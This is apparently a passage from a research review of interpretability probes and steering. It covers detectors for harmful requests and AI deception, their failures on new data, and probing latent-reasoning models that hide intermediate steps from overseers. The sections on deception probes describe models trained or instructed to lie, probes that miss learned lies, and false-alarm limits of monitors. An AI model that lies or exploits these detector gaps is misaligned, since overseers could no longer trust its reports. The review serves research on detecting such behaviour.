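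The third decoder was an MLP with one hidden layer, which also had to beat a copy trained on shuffled labels. A lens counted as successful if the right answer was among its ten highest-scoring tokens on more than 10% of examples at the best layer.

| Simplest decoder that found the answer | Pairs of task and model |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 61 |
| Tuned lens | 1 |
| MLP | 5 |
| None | 5 |

Steering worked on 10 of the 11 pairs that the logit lens missed, including all five that no decoder could read. Steering also counted as working if its accuracy was above 10%. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, for example, steering produced the right first letter every time. Both lenses found that letter in 8% of cases, but the MLP found it in 91%, compared with 35% for the MLP's control.

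The five unread pairs are weaker evidence than they seem. Three of them concern the colours of objects, and common colours are so few that ten guesses usually include the right one. The shuffled control scored between 88% and 99% on this task, which left the real MLP little room to do better.

Nadaf also steered one thing and decoded another. The steering vector supplies something like an instruction to name the capital, whereas he used the decoders to look for the answer, such as "Paris". An unsteered model may never have computed the answer. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, he could read an object's colour with the logit lens in 1% of cases before steering and 92% afterwards, which fits this explanation.

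In Llama models, however, the answer stayed almost undetectable with the logit lens even after successful steering. The scoring may partly explain this. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's actual next-token scores, so it can't miss a token that the model is about to output. But steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the first few tokens of output, while the lens result counted only if the answer's first token showed up immediately.

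Billa's results suggest that steering tends to work better where reading is more accurate, provided both target the same thing. He steered towards particular answers and compared the effect with how often the logit lens read the right answer. Across 24 sets of prompts with two possible answers each, the rank correlation between the best lens accuracy and the largest steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering towards a continent raised its probability by 0.77, whereas steering towards "odd" or "even" typically changed it by less than 0.01.

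Billa explains this by the fact that the output step is roughly linear. If $C$ is the map from activations to token scores, then

$$C(h+d) \approx C(h) + C(d)$$

so a vector $d$ works if the output step already translates it into the right token. This explanation applies best to late layers, where little other computation remains.

Billa also found layers where an MLP probe could read the answer but the logit lens couldn't, and where steering had no effect. These layers might hold the answer in a format that steering can't change. But on questions about capitals, the MLP probe was right every time, while Gemma 2 2B answered only 60% correctly, so the probe probably computed some of the answers itself.

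### A robot's progress through a task

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, separate three claims that a probing study might make:

- **Weak decodability.** A linear probe predicts the variable on new inputs of the same kind as its training data.
- **Strong decodability.** The same probe, without retraining, still predicts the variable after the experimenter changes the parts of the input that determine it.
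- **Steerability.** Moving the activations along the probe's direction changes the model's actions as a real change in the variable would.

They tested these on π0.5, a model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot arm's movements. The variable was task progress, expressed as the share of the task's time remaining.

Progress was weakly decodable, with an R² of 0.95 at the first layer of the language part. The group then changed the object named in the instruction, for example from "pear" to "apple", without changing the images. The arm was now making no progress on the instructed task, but the probe's predictions barely changed. The probe had apparently learned to predict progress from the images alone.

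The group trained another probe at layer 10, adding inputs with the wrong object and labelling them all as no progress. This probe responded to the instruction, but its R² on ordinary inputs fell to 0.33. They call this strong decodability, but it doesn't meet their definition, which rules out retraining on the changed inputs. The probe may simply have learned to detect when the instruction and the movement don't match.

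For the steering test, they moved the activations along the first probe's weights $w$ by just enough to change its reading by a chosen amount $\Delta$:

$$z' = z + \frac{\Delta}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

The move was meant to advance the task by 20%, but probes at later layers showed no change in progress. The robot's actions also didn't resemble those from the corresponding later moment in a demonstration.

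The result supports the conclusion that this direction at the first layer has little influence, which is narrower than Bhardwaj and colleagues' conclusion that progress is not steerable. They steered with the probe whose readings had not changed with the instruction, rather than the one whose readings had. The test was also very demanding, because the arm and the objects are in different places at a later moment. For example, a policy that used progress only to decide when to stop would fail it.

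### Any algorithm can fit any network

All these interventions change activations along straight directions. Some variables have other formats, so it seems natural to allow nonlinear maps too. DAS would then replace the rotation $R$ with any reversible function $\varphi$, swap some coordinates of $\varphi(h)$, and map the result back.

The 2025 paper by Sutter and colleagues on the non-linear representation dilemma proves that this makes the test meaningless. With no limit on $\varphi$, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, under five conditions:

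1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

These conditions are mild. The injectivity result for transformers supports the second condition, and the third seems to hold in practice, even for models with large vocabularies.

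In the proof, $\varphi$ can calculate the algorithm's variable itself, whether or not the network ever does. This is possible because every input has its own activations, so $\varphi$ can identify the input from them. After the swap, the reverse map has to turn the mixed coordinates back into activations. It can be built to return activations that lead to the output the algorithm predicts, and the third condition guarantees that these exist. The network then produces the predicted output, but only because $\varphi$ was built this way.

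The proof shows that such a map exists but not that it can be learned from data, so the group tried to train some. One task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm's variable was whether the two names appear in the same order both times or in reverse order the second time. The models were versions of Pythia with 31 to 410 million parameters, and the map $\varphi$ was a reversible neural network.

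Interchange accuracy on held-out sentences reached 100% in models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. For the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map fitted almost perfectly at every stage of training, even though the model only started to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. A perfect score from a map this flexible is therefore no evidence of what a model has learned.

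Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because restricting the maps to linear ones avoids triviality but risks missing variables in other formats. Interventions, which were meant to settle what probes could not, also depend on an assumption about format. The family of maps determines what counts as changing one variable while leaving the rest alone, just as the family of probes determines what counts as readable. Geiger and his co-authors include this dependence in their definition, under which a network implements an algorithm only relative to a chosen class of maps.

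### Can the dilemma be avoided?

One reply is to use the simplest map that works. In the experiment with names, a linear map came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model, and its accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's. Simpler nonlinear maps also began to fit as training progressed. So the complexity a map needs tells us something about the model, even when the best achievable score doesn't. But nobody has a principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map, and probes have the same problem.

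Geiger and colleagues noted in 2025 that there was no known case of a pretrained large language model using a variable in a nonlinear format. This is only a modest reason to start with linear maps, because most searches have used nothing else. Linear maps can also give misleading results. They sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, and a linear map is enough to produce parasite features.

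Another reply is to test the map on new inputs. Ordinary held-out sentences aren't enough, because the maps for random models passed that test. But accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, apparently because the map had learned facts about particular names instead of a general rule about their order. Withholding whole words or topics from training is therefore a much better check, and it takes little extra work. It probably wouldn't detect parasite features, because a direction for gender and a direction for the verb's number would both work on new sentences. Deleting the supposed variable can detect them, as it did with the carry.

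The most convincing design may be to find the direction without using the model's outputs. A parasite arises because the search adjusts its map until the outputs come out right, which can connect unrelated directions. This can't happen if an experimenter fits a probe to labels alone and then edits the activations along its direction without further training. The probe could still pick up a correlated variable, as in the example of nouns that end in "s", so the experimenter should predict a change in output that is specific enough to tell the two variables apart.

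Nanda and colleagues' edits to Othello-GPT's board meet this standard because the "mine" and "yours" directions came from probes trained with only board labels. The legal moves after an edit also depend on the other discs, so a chance connection between two directions is very unlikely to explain why the network's predictions matched the edited board so closely.

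## Do probes still work on data unlike their training data?

A probe learns whatever best predicts its training labels, which may not be the variable the labels are meant to measure. The topic, wording or length of a text can correlate with the variable in one dataset but not in another.

Suppose an experimenter takes harmful requests from a dataset of questions and harmless requests from a dataset of commands. Let $v$ be 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, and let $c$ be 1 for questions and −1 for commands. The model stores both along directions, but the second on a larger scale:

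$$h_1 = v, \qquad h_2 = 3c$$

In the training data $c$ always equals $v$, so a probe could be perfect using either activation alone. A penalty on large weights favours weights in proportion to the activations, here 1 and 3, because a larger activation adds more to the score for the same weight. The probe's score is then $h_1 + 3h_2 = v + 9c$.

| Request | Score | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|
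| Harmful question | 10 | Yes |
| Harmless question | 8 | No |
| Harmful command | −8 | No |
| Harmless command | −10 | Yes |

A random fifth of the dataset held out for testing also contains only harmful questions and harmless commands, so the probe scores 100% on it. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful questions, harmless questions, harmful commands and harmless commands, its accuracy would be 50% and its AUC 0.75. It would misclassify every harmful command and harmless question, even though the model has a clean direction for harmfulness.

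### Probes for harmful requests

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, looked for this problem in probes that detect harmful requests. They took the last layer's activations at the last token from seven chat models and trained support vector machines on them. The harmless requests came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. After the usual test on a held-out 20%, they tried the same probes on three other datasets. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests, and Dolly contains only harmless ones. These are the results for Gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model:

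| Harmful training data | Accuracy on held-out 20% | HarmBench flagged | AdvBench flagged | Dolly wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 29.5% | 34.2% | 15.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8% | 7.5% | 11.9% | 9.4% |

The first probe missed about 70% of the requests in HarmBench. The second flagged about as many harmless requests as harmful ones, so it did no better than chance. Larger models didn't help. On Llama 3.1 70B, the ForbiddenQuestions probe detected at most 0.5% of the requests in either harmful dataset. A lower threshold would detect more harmful requests, but someone who had seen only the 98.8% result would have had no reason to lower it.

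The group then asked how much of the held-out accuracy requires a language model at all. They trained a Naive Bayes classifier, which counts words and short runs of words (n-grams) in the text and never sees an activation. Apart from a constant, its score is

$$\sum_w n_w \log\frac{P(w \mid \text{harmful})}{P(w \mid \text{harmless})}$$

where $n_w$ is the number of times that word or run $w$ occurs in the request. On held-out splits it was 84% to 100% accurate, and usually above 95%. A probe's near-perfect score on such a split is therefore weak evidence that it reads anything deeper than vocabulary. It doesn't prove that the probe relies on the same words, and the group didn't test Naive Bayes on the unfamiliar datasets.

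A more direct test changed the content of the requests but kept their form. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, replaced the harmful words with harmless ones, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should not flag these cleaned requests. After training on Alpaca and AdvBench, the Gemma probe flagged 75.6% of the cleaned AdvBench requests. With JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests, it flagged 92%. When GPT-4o rephrased the cleaned AdvBench requests without making them harmful, the probe flagged 17.3%. Probes also wrongly flagged 40–80% of a set of harmless questions with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

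These tests show that the probes depended heavily on phrasing and vocabulary. The cleaning was imperfect because its instructions called for replacements that sounded or looked similar, and one example in the instructions changed "launder money" to "lauder clothes". But odd wording alone probably doesn't explain such high false-alarm rates, since questions like the ones about Python were in ordinary English.

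Wang and colleagues trained all three of their classifiers on the same narrow data, in which every request with a certain phrasing was harmful, so nothing in training separated the phrasing from the harm. The fact that logistic regression and an MLP also failed on the cleaned data therefore doesn't show that shallow pattern-learning is inherent to probing, as the group concludes. Three of the models were right 96.5% to 100% of the time when asked whether requests were safe, so they can evidently compute harmfulness, at least when asked.

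### What should a truth probe's labels be?

People can mostly agree on whether a request is harmful. Truth and deception are harder to label, because a probe for a model's beliefs needs labels that record what the model believes rather than what is true.

Azaria and Mitchell trained some of the first truth probes in 2023 on simple statements about animals, cities, chemical elements and similar topics. They tested each probe on a topic left out of its training data, a stricter test than a random split. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes on LLaMA 30B and also tested them on negated versions of some of the statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". At one late layer, accuracy fell from 82.1% on scientific facts to 37.3% on negated ones. Five of the six probes that had seen no negations in training scored below 50%.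 Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to 56.8%.

A score below chance suggests that the probe relies on a cue that points the wrong way. The probe may have learned to detect whether "earth" and "orbits the sun" belong together, which indicates truth in a plain statement and falsehood in a negated one. A statement is then true if it has either that association or a "not", but not both (an XOR). *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports the same inversion in early layers, with an AUC close to 0 on negated statements, but not in middle layers. Levinstein and Herrmann probed three late layers of a 60-layer model (52, 56 and the last), so probing too early a layer can't explain their result.

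Levinstein and Herrmann's other objection applies even to a probe that handles negation. The labels record whether a statement is true, but a model can be mistaken. To label the model's beliefs instead, an experimenter would already need to know them. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that asking the model is unreliable because its answer may be false, and that a language model produces only text, whereas a person's investments or travel plans can reveal what they believe. No question is neutral either, because every prompt gives the model new context.

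A model can also deceive without stating anything false. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models reliably do this with misleading statements, so labels for falsehood do not cover all deception.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, are mainly concerned with strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They argue that nobody yet has examples that we can confidently label as this. The apparent examples have at least three other explanations:

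- **A trained reflex.** Someone can fine-tune a model to give wrong answers to any user called Alice. The model may only be responding to the name, without any aim concerning what Alice believes. To find out, one would have to vary what the other party knows and see whether the behaviour adapts, as a poker player's bluffing does.
- **Role-play.** In one test scenario, the model is a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility, and the President asks about a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply described the agent's posture and tone of voice, as a novel would. When the researchers asked Gemini who would write prompts like those in this benchmark, it often answered that an AI safety researcher would.
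- **A changed belief.** If a system prompt tells Gemini that it is Qwen, a different company's model, Gemini will claim to be Qwen. This contradicts its usual answer, but the researchers found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim and think that the prompt may really have changed its belief.

One way around the problem is to take labels from the model's written reasoning, where it may state a plan to deceive. Smith and colleagues consider this sound for current models, but the method labels deception as honest if the model doesn't write it down. A probe could also score well just by detecting words about deceiving. Another way is to train a false belief into a model, but the experimenter then has to verify that the model holds that belief.

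*Did you lie?* (2026) attempts that verification for 13 reasoning models trained to lie. It presents evidence, from their written reasoning and from new situations, that the models hold the belief they deny, and finds that most earlier models of this kind lack such evidence. Detectors worked better on more capable models when prompts told the models to lie, but every detector based on activations did much worse when the lying came from training. Good results on instructed lies are therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch lies a model has learned to tell.

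### Retesting deception probes

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published linear probes for strategic deception. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues retested three of these, along with five probes from other groups, in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026). They gave three language models 15 personas, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and asked each persona about 100 questions on which its beliefs contradict the facts. The same models also answered as ordinary assistants. The researchers tested whether the probes ranked the assistant's true answers above the persona's false ones.

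In this form of the test, the system prompt gives the answer away, because every false answer follows a persona prompt. A probe could have learned to do this from its training data, since several of the training sets had the same flaw. The group therefore ran a second version, in which they placed both answers after the same persona prompt. A third test checked whether the probes confuse truth with obedience. For example, it asked for 7 + 6 with the answer in square brackets, and compared "(13)", which is correct but disobedient, with "[11]". These are the AUCs of five probes on Llama 3.3 70B:

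| Training data | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie or be honest (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements, some negated | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
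| Similar statements, plus right and wrong answers after an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Seven of the eight older probes ranked obedient falsehoods above disobedient truths. The eighth did well on that test but scored 0.196 on the first persona test, meaning it ranked most of those answers backwards.

The last row is the group's own probe. Its perfect score on obedience is expected, because its training data was designed to separate truth from obedience. The 0.976 is more impressive, because the training data contained no personas. That score is good evidence that the choice of training data caused much of the earlier failure. Other cues probably remain, though. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the obedience test and two similar ones, but its AUC was only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt.

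The label problem affects this study too. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. They chose this definition for safety reasons, since a user can be misled whatever the model's motive. Someone who regards role-play as honest could argue that a probe tracking the persona's beliefs is working correctly.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) also supports training probes on varied data. Probes trained on one of five types of truth worked on the other four, but failed to detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the types together did well on all of them. Its training data covered every type in the test, so the result shows that one direction can work for all of them, but not that it would work on a new type.

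A detector with a high AUC can also miss nearly all lies of a kind that is rare in its test data. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a detector with an AUC of 0.98 on Llama 3.3 70B. In 2,806 of the 2,928 deceptive test responses, the model had been instructed to deceive, and the detector separated these responses from truthful ones almost perfectly. It flagged only 2% of the other 122, in which the model lied without such an instruction.

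A probe with a high AUC can miss many cases, not just uncommon ones, when its threshold is set to limit false alarms. In *AgentDecept* (2026), which tests AI agents that use tools, a probe for falsified reports had an AUC of 0.979. With a threshold that flags 2% of neutral turns, it detected 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification, and at 1% it detected 18.9%. False alarms also add up over a long run. If they were independent, a harmless run of 50 turns would have a 64% chance of at least one at the 2% setting.

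### Probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained probes on a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their results informed the probes now running in Gemini. Users' prompts vary in length much more than training examples do. The harmful requests in the training data had fewer than 10,000 tokens, while the long test prompts, mostly computer code, averaged over 900,000.

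A probe produces a score at every token, so it needs a rule for pooling the scores into one. The simplest is the average:

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top h_j$$

Suppose a probe scores each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request at 10 and each harmless token at −1. In a 200-token prompt containing the request, the average score is 4.5, but in a 900,000-token prompt it is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for an entirely harmless prompt. Using the highest token score instead avoids this dilution, but it gives a long prompt many more chances of a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scored above the threshold, about 59% of harmless 900,000-token prompts would trigger one.

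Kramár and colleagues found both problems in practice. An attention probe is a more flexible version of the average because it learns how much weight to give each token.

| Classifier | Short harmful requests missed | Long ones missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
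| Attention probe, highest-scoring tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 21.93% |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring window of ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The overall error covers nine test sets and weights false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Among probes trained only on short prompts, the best compromise averaged over ten neighbouring tokens at a time and took the highest average. Training on long prompts worked slightly better but took 22 times as much compute. The differences among the best methods are within the error bars, but the plain average clearly fails on long prompts.

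Kramár and colleagues conclude that probes need both a suitable pooling rule and varied training data. The table supports the first claim much better than the second, because all but one of its probes were trained on the same mixture of data. That mixture included multi-turn conversations, yet the ten-token probe still missed 26% of harmful conversations. Varied training data therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe will work well, even on a type of input the data covers. They also say that their methods do little against people who adapt their prompts to avoid detection.

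The probe's main advantage is that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Gemini 2.5 Flash, because the model being probed has already computed the activations. Gemini made slightly fewer errors by reading the prompts. Using the probe for clear cases and Gemini for the uncertain 8% gave a lower error than either alone, though again with wide error bars.

### Three tests of a probe

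A probe should be tested on a new dataset that differs in more than its subject. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe for lies on facts from one field, such as history, and tested it on others, such as geography and science. The AUC was 1.0 in every case, but all the lies followed the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template. A better test also changes the source, the format and the prompt, much as the DINOv3 test changed the drawing style. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) suggests that the prompt matters most. Across 2,000 deception probes, the design of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. The experimenter should also fix the threshold before seeing the new data, and report detection and false alarms separately for each type of case.

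If a probe fails on a new dataset, the variable may still have a direction there. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) notes that a truth probe can fail while truth remains linearly recoverable. Training another probe on part of the new data can show whether the variable is still recoverable.

Counterfactual pairs help to identify the cue. The experimenter writes two versions of an input, $x$ and $x'$, that differ in only one respect, and measures how much the score changes:

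$$\Delta = w^\top\big(h(x') - h(x)\big)$$

In the example of questions and commands, making a harmless request harmful raises the score by 2 in either form. The probe would therefore pass a test that checks only whether the harmful version scores higher. But turning a command into a question raises the score by 18, so the probe mostly responds to the form of the request. Testing a probe requires both pairs that change only the variable and pairs that change only a suspected cue. The robot-progress probe in the previous section failed a test with the first type of pair, because its readings barely changed when the instruction did.

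A text-only classifier shows how much of a probe's score requires activations. It should use the same training examples and new test datasets as the probe. A word-count model is the minimum comparison, and a language model that reads the text is a much stronger one. For lies, Anthropic found in 2025 that asking a model whether its own statements were truthful gave an average AUC of 0.82. The best method they tried also used prompting, with a model they had fine-tuned for honesty, and reached 0.88.

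A probe that only matches such a classifier may still be worth using because it takes little compute, as with Gemini. A probe that clearly beats the classifier is using information that is easier to read from the activations than from the text. For deception, this comparison would be most informative when the text doesn't show whether the model is lying. The same false sentence may be a mistake by one model and a lie by another, and a classifier that sees only the text has to give both the same score. But to test whether a probe can distinguish them, an experimenter has to know which model was lying.

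## Can probes read models that reason without words?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so an overseer can read the text as well as probe the activations. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, used linear probes to find when such models compute each step. A typical problem was "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2; A = ?". For Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers trained a separate probe for every token position, layer and variable, and tested the probes on problems that contained no sums from the training problems.

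Before the model began to write its reasoning, the best probes were 18% accurate for A, 23% for B and 51% for C. While it was writing, they reached 100% for all three. In another set of problems, one variable did not affect the answer, and no probe read it with more than 44% accuracy. Changing the activations of the written steps could change the final answer, but changing those of the problem statement could not. The model therefore seems to calculate as it writes, at least on short sums for which the prompt includes worked examples.

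A latent reasoning model carries out its intermediate steps in activations and writes only the answer. An overseer has no written reasoning to read, so they would have to rely on probes and similar tools instead.

### Feeding a state back, or repeating layers

To write one token of reasoning, a language model turns its final activations $h_t$ into scores, picks a token, and uses that token's embedding as the next input. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens to choose from, so each choice passes on at most 15.6 bits. Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, skips the choice and feeds the activations straight back:

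$$x_{t+1} = h_t$$

A special marker starts this loop. After a fixed number of latent steps (six in most of the experiments below), another marker ends it and the model writes its answer. CODI, a 2025 method by Shen and colleagues, works the same way but first passes $h_t$ through a small MLP.

Both methods train on written reasoning. Coconut starts with a model that writes out every step, and each stage of training then replaces one more written step with latent ones. CODI trains a single model both to write out its reasoning (the teacher mode) and to reason in latent steps (the student mode). An extra loss pulls the student's activations just before the answer towards the teacher's.

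Reasoning without words is attractive because it is faster. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) trained several versions of Llama 3.2 1B on grade-school maths problems. The version that wrote out its reasoning solved 59.4% of them, using about 30 tokens per problem. CODI, which reasons in latent steps, solved 56.0% using about 13, counting those steps.

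Other designs repeat layers instead. Huginn, a language model that Geiping and colleagues presented in 2025, runs the same block of layers many times before it produces a token. A hierarchical reasoning model (HRM) repeats two small transformers, $f_L$ and $f_H$, each of which updates its own state:

$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L,\; z_H + \tilde{x}), \qquad z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H,\; z_L)$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the embedded input, such as a Sudoku grid. The model updates the low-level state $z_L$ twice for each update of the high-level state $z_H$. After two such cycles, an output step turns $z_H$ into an answer for every cell, and the procedure repeats up to 16 times.

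### Are the latent steps used at all?

Reading a latent step can explain an answer only if the answer depends on that step. To test for dependence, Dilgren and Wiegreffe ended the loop early, after zero to five of the six steps, and checked whether the answer changed. They used Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B.

PrOntoQA and ProsQA are sets of logic puzzles that list rules such as "every dax is a wug" and ask which category something belongs to. On both sets, the latent models almost always gave the same answer with no latent steps. Models that wrote their reasoning needed 47% to 98% of it before their answers settled. On the maths problems, every latent model needed at least some of its steps.

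Coconut's advantage on ProsQA probably came from its training data. The GPT-2 version scored 98.0%, compared with 76.0% for a version trained to answer immediately, but of the two, only Coconut had seen written solutions in training. Dilgren and Wiegreffe then trained models that could each answer immediately, write out their reasoning or use latent steps. In these models, Coconut's latent steps did not improve accuracy on either logic task, and CODI's changed it by at most 0.4 points.

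*The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) found much the same. Its Coconut version of GPT-2 scored 99.0% on ProsQA with six latent steps and 96.6% with none. Under the logit lens, the final answer was the leading candidate from the start, whereas Hao and colleagues had proposed that Coconut searches several paths through the rules in parallel. Someone who probed only the latent steps would find the answer there and might think the model had worked it out in those steps, although it had mostly done so while processing the question.

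Results are similar in larger models. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied Coconut-type models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained a linear map from latent steps to the activations that the corresponding written steps would produce. The map raised the cosine similarity between the two by 0.61, so the latent steps evidently contain readable information about the written ones. Yet removing all the latent steps changed only 10.7% of answers. Inserting latent steps from another problem changed 2.5%, whereas inserting another problem's written reasoning changed 95%.

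Chang and colleagues nevertheless call the early latent steps causally critical, partly because small edits to them changed up to 24.1% of answers. But they chose those edits to push the model towards a particular answer. An edit that has more effect than deleting everything has probably added information, so its effect is weak evidence of what the model relies on when it runs unedited.

### Finding the intermediate results

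Maths problems are a better test case because the latent steps matter there. In 2025, researchers studied a CODI version of Llama 3.2 1B on problems with two intermediate results. For example, if a team of 3 recruits 5 members and then everyone recruits 2 more people, the intermediate results are 8 and 16, and the answer is 24. Across 1,000 of these problems, the logit lens usually found the first intermediate result at the third latent step and the second at the fifth.

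The group then replaced latent steps with averages from other problems. At the third and fifth steps, accuracy stayed the same when those problems had the same intermediate result and fell when they had different ones. Neither replacement affected accuracy at the other steps. The third and fifth steps therefore hold the intermediate results in a form that works across problems.

A further test measured how well the model could answer from its latent steps alone. The group replaced the activations for the numbers in the problem with averages over many variants, after which the model almost never answered correctly. Restoring the original latent steps raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. Latent steps from other problems with the same intermediate results worked equally well. So the model uses the intermediate results in its latent steps, but it also takes a good deal of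 information directly from the question.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for complete solutions to ordinary maths problems in the models' latent steps. In one problem, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The reference solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. For each step, they listed the ten tokens that the logit lens ranked highest, then searched backwards from the answer. They counted a solution as found if every intermediate result was on a list and the numbers needed to calculate it appeared earlier. In the Coconut version of GPT-2, the lists contained 10 and 3, then 30, then 5 and 8, then 40, and finally 70.

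That model's lists contained the reference solution for 54% of the problems it solved. Accepting alternative solutions raised the figure to 65%, and also counting numbers from the question as found raised it to 93%. With both changes, the figures for the other three models were 65% to 71%, but they were only 8% to 17% if the question's numbers didn't count. Those models mostly store results, without the numbers that went into them.

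As a control, the researchers looked for solutions to five other problems with the same number of steps, and found at least one only 2% to 8% of the time. Ten tokens per step are therefore not enough to spell out just any solution. But those solutions mostly involve other numbers, so searching for wrong calculations with the question's own numbers would have been a stricter control.

When a model answered incorrectly, its lists still contained a correct solution 24% to 36% of the time. Part of the gap between right and wrong answers comes from the search method, which also required the correct answer to be among the top ten tokens at the answer position. Only 46.5% to 56.0% of wrong answers met this requirement. Of those, at least 43% had a correct solution in the lists.

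### Verifying a solution nobody knows in advance

Searching for a known solution is of little use to an overseer who doesn't have one. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore also developed a method that starts from the latent steps:

1. Take the highest-ranked whole number at each latent step as a possible result.
2. List every sum, difference, product or quotient that would give this result, using earlier results, highly ranked numbers from the step before, and numbers from the question.
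3. For each candidate calculation, write three new versions of the question, each with one of the calculation's inputs changed.
4. Run the model on them and check whether the number at that latent step changes to the new result.
5. Work backwards from the answer, joining the calculations that pass.

If a latent step shows 30, the model might have multiplied 10 by 3 or added 10 and 20. If it multiplied, changing the question from 3 crosswords to 4 should change the number to 40.

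They tried this on 460 problems in which no number occurs twice. For the Coconut version of GPT-2, they could verify a full solution for 93% of correct answers when each calculation had to pass one of its three tests, 84% when it had to pass two, and 67% when it had to pass all three. The 67% figure is the most convincing, because a wrong candidate that needs to pass only one test has three chances to do so by luck. The rates for incorrect answers were up to 62 percentage points lower.

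The abstract's claim of success for a majority of correct answers doesn't hold for every model. The Coconut version of Llama scored up to 49 points lower than the GPT-2 version, so its score on that comparison was at most 44%. The two CODI models differed by no more than 8 points.

A failed verification could be a useful warning sign because it happens much more often with wrong answers. But it doesn't show what went wrong, since the model may have skipped a step, stored it in a form that the logit lens can't translate, or switched to a different method when the question changed. Verification also changes the question rather than the activations, so it shows that a latent step tracks a calculation but not that the answer depends on it. The replacement experiment on team sizes is better evidence of that dependence.

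### Every step, or a shortcut?

Word problems usually need only a few steps. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, used a task that can be made as long as one likes. The model receives whole numbers $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and has to compute

$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

where "mod 50" means keeping the remainder after division by 50. The answer is the last $s$. They trained a small CODI model with three layers and six latent steps.

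With three inputs there is one intermediate result, $s_2$. The logit lens and linear probes could read it at all six latent steps. Neither could read the last input, $x_3$, at any latent step, but linear probes could read it at the answer position. To see which positions matter, Liang and Pan changed one input and then restored the original activations at a single position. After a change to $x_2$, restoring the marker that starts the latent steps brought accuracy back to 100%. Restoring the first latent step recovered about 80%, restoring the second recovered about 70% in the earlier layers, and restoring any later step recovered nothing. After a change to $x_3$, restoring the answer position helped, but restoring latent steps never did.

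The model therefore calculates $s_2$ almost immediately and combines it with $x_3$ at the end. It keeps a readable copy of $s_2$ through all six latent steps, but from the third step on, a correct copy in only one step isn't enough to correct the answer. A probe that reads $s_2$ perfectly at the sixth step wouldn't show where the model calculated it.

Both intermediate results were readable with four inputs, but only the last one or two were readable with five to 32 inputs. Giving the model more layers or as many as 20 latent steps didn't produce a longer chain.

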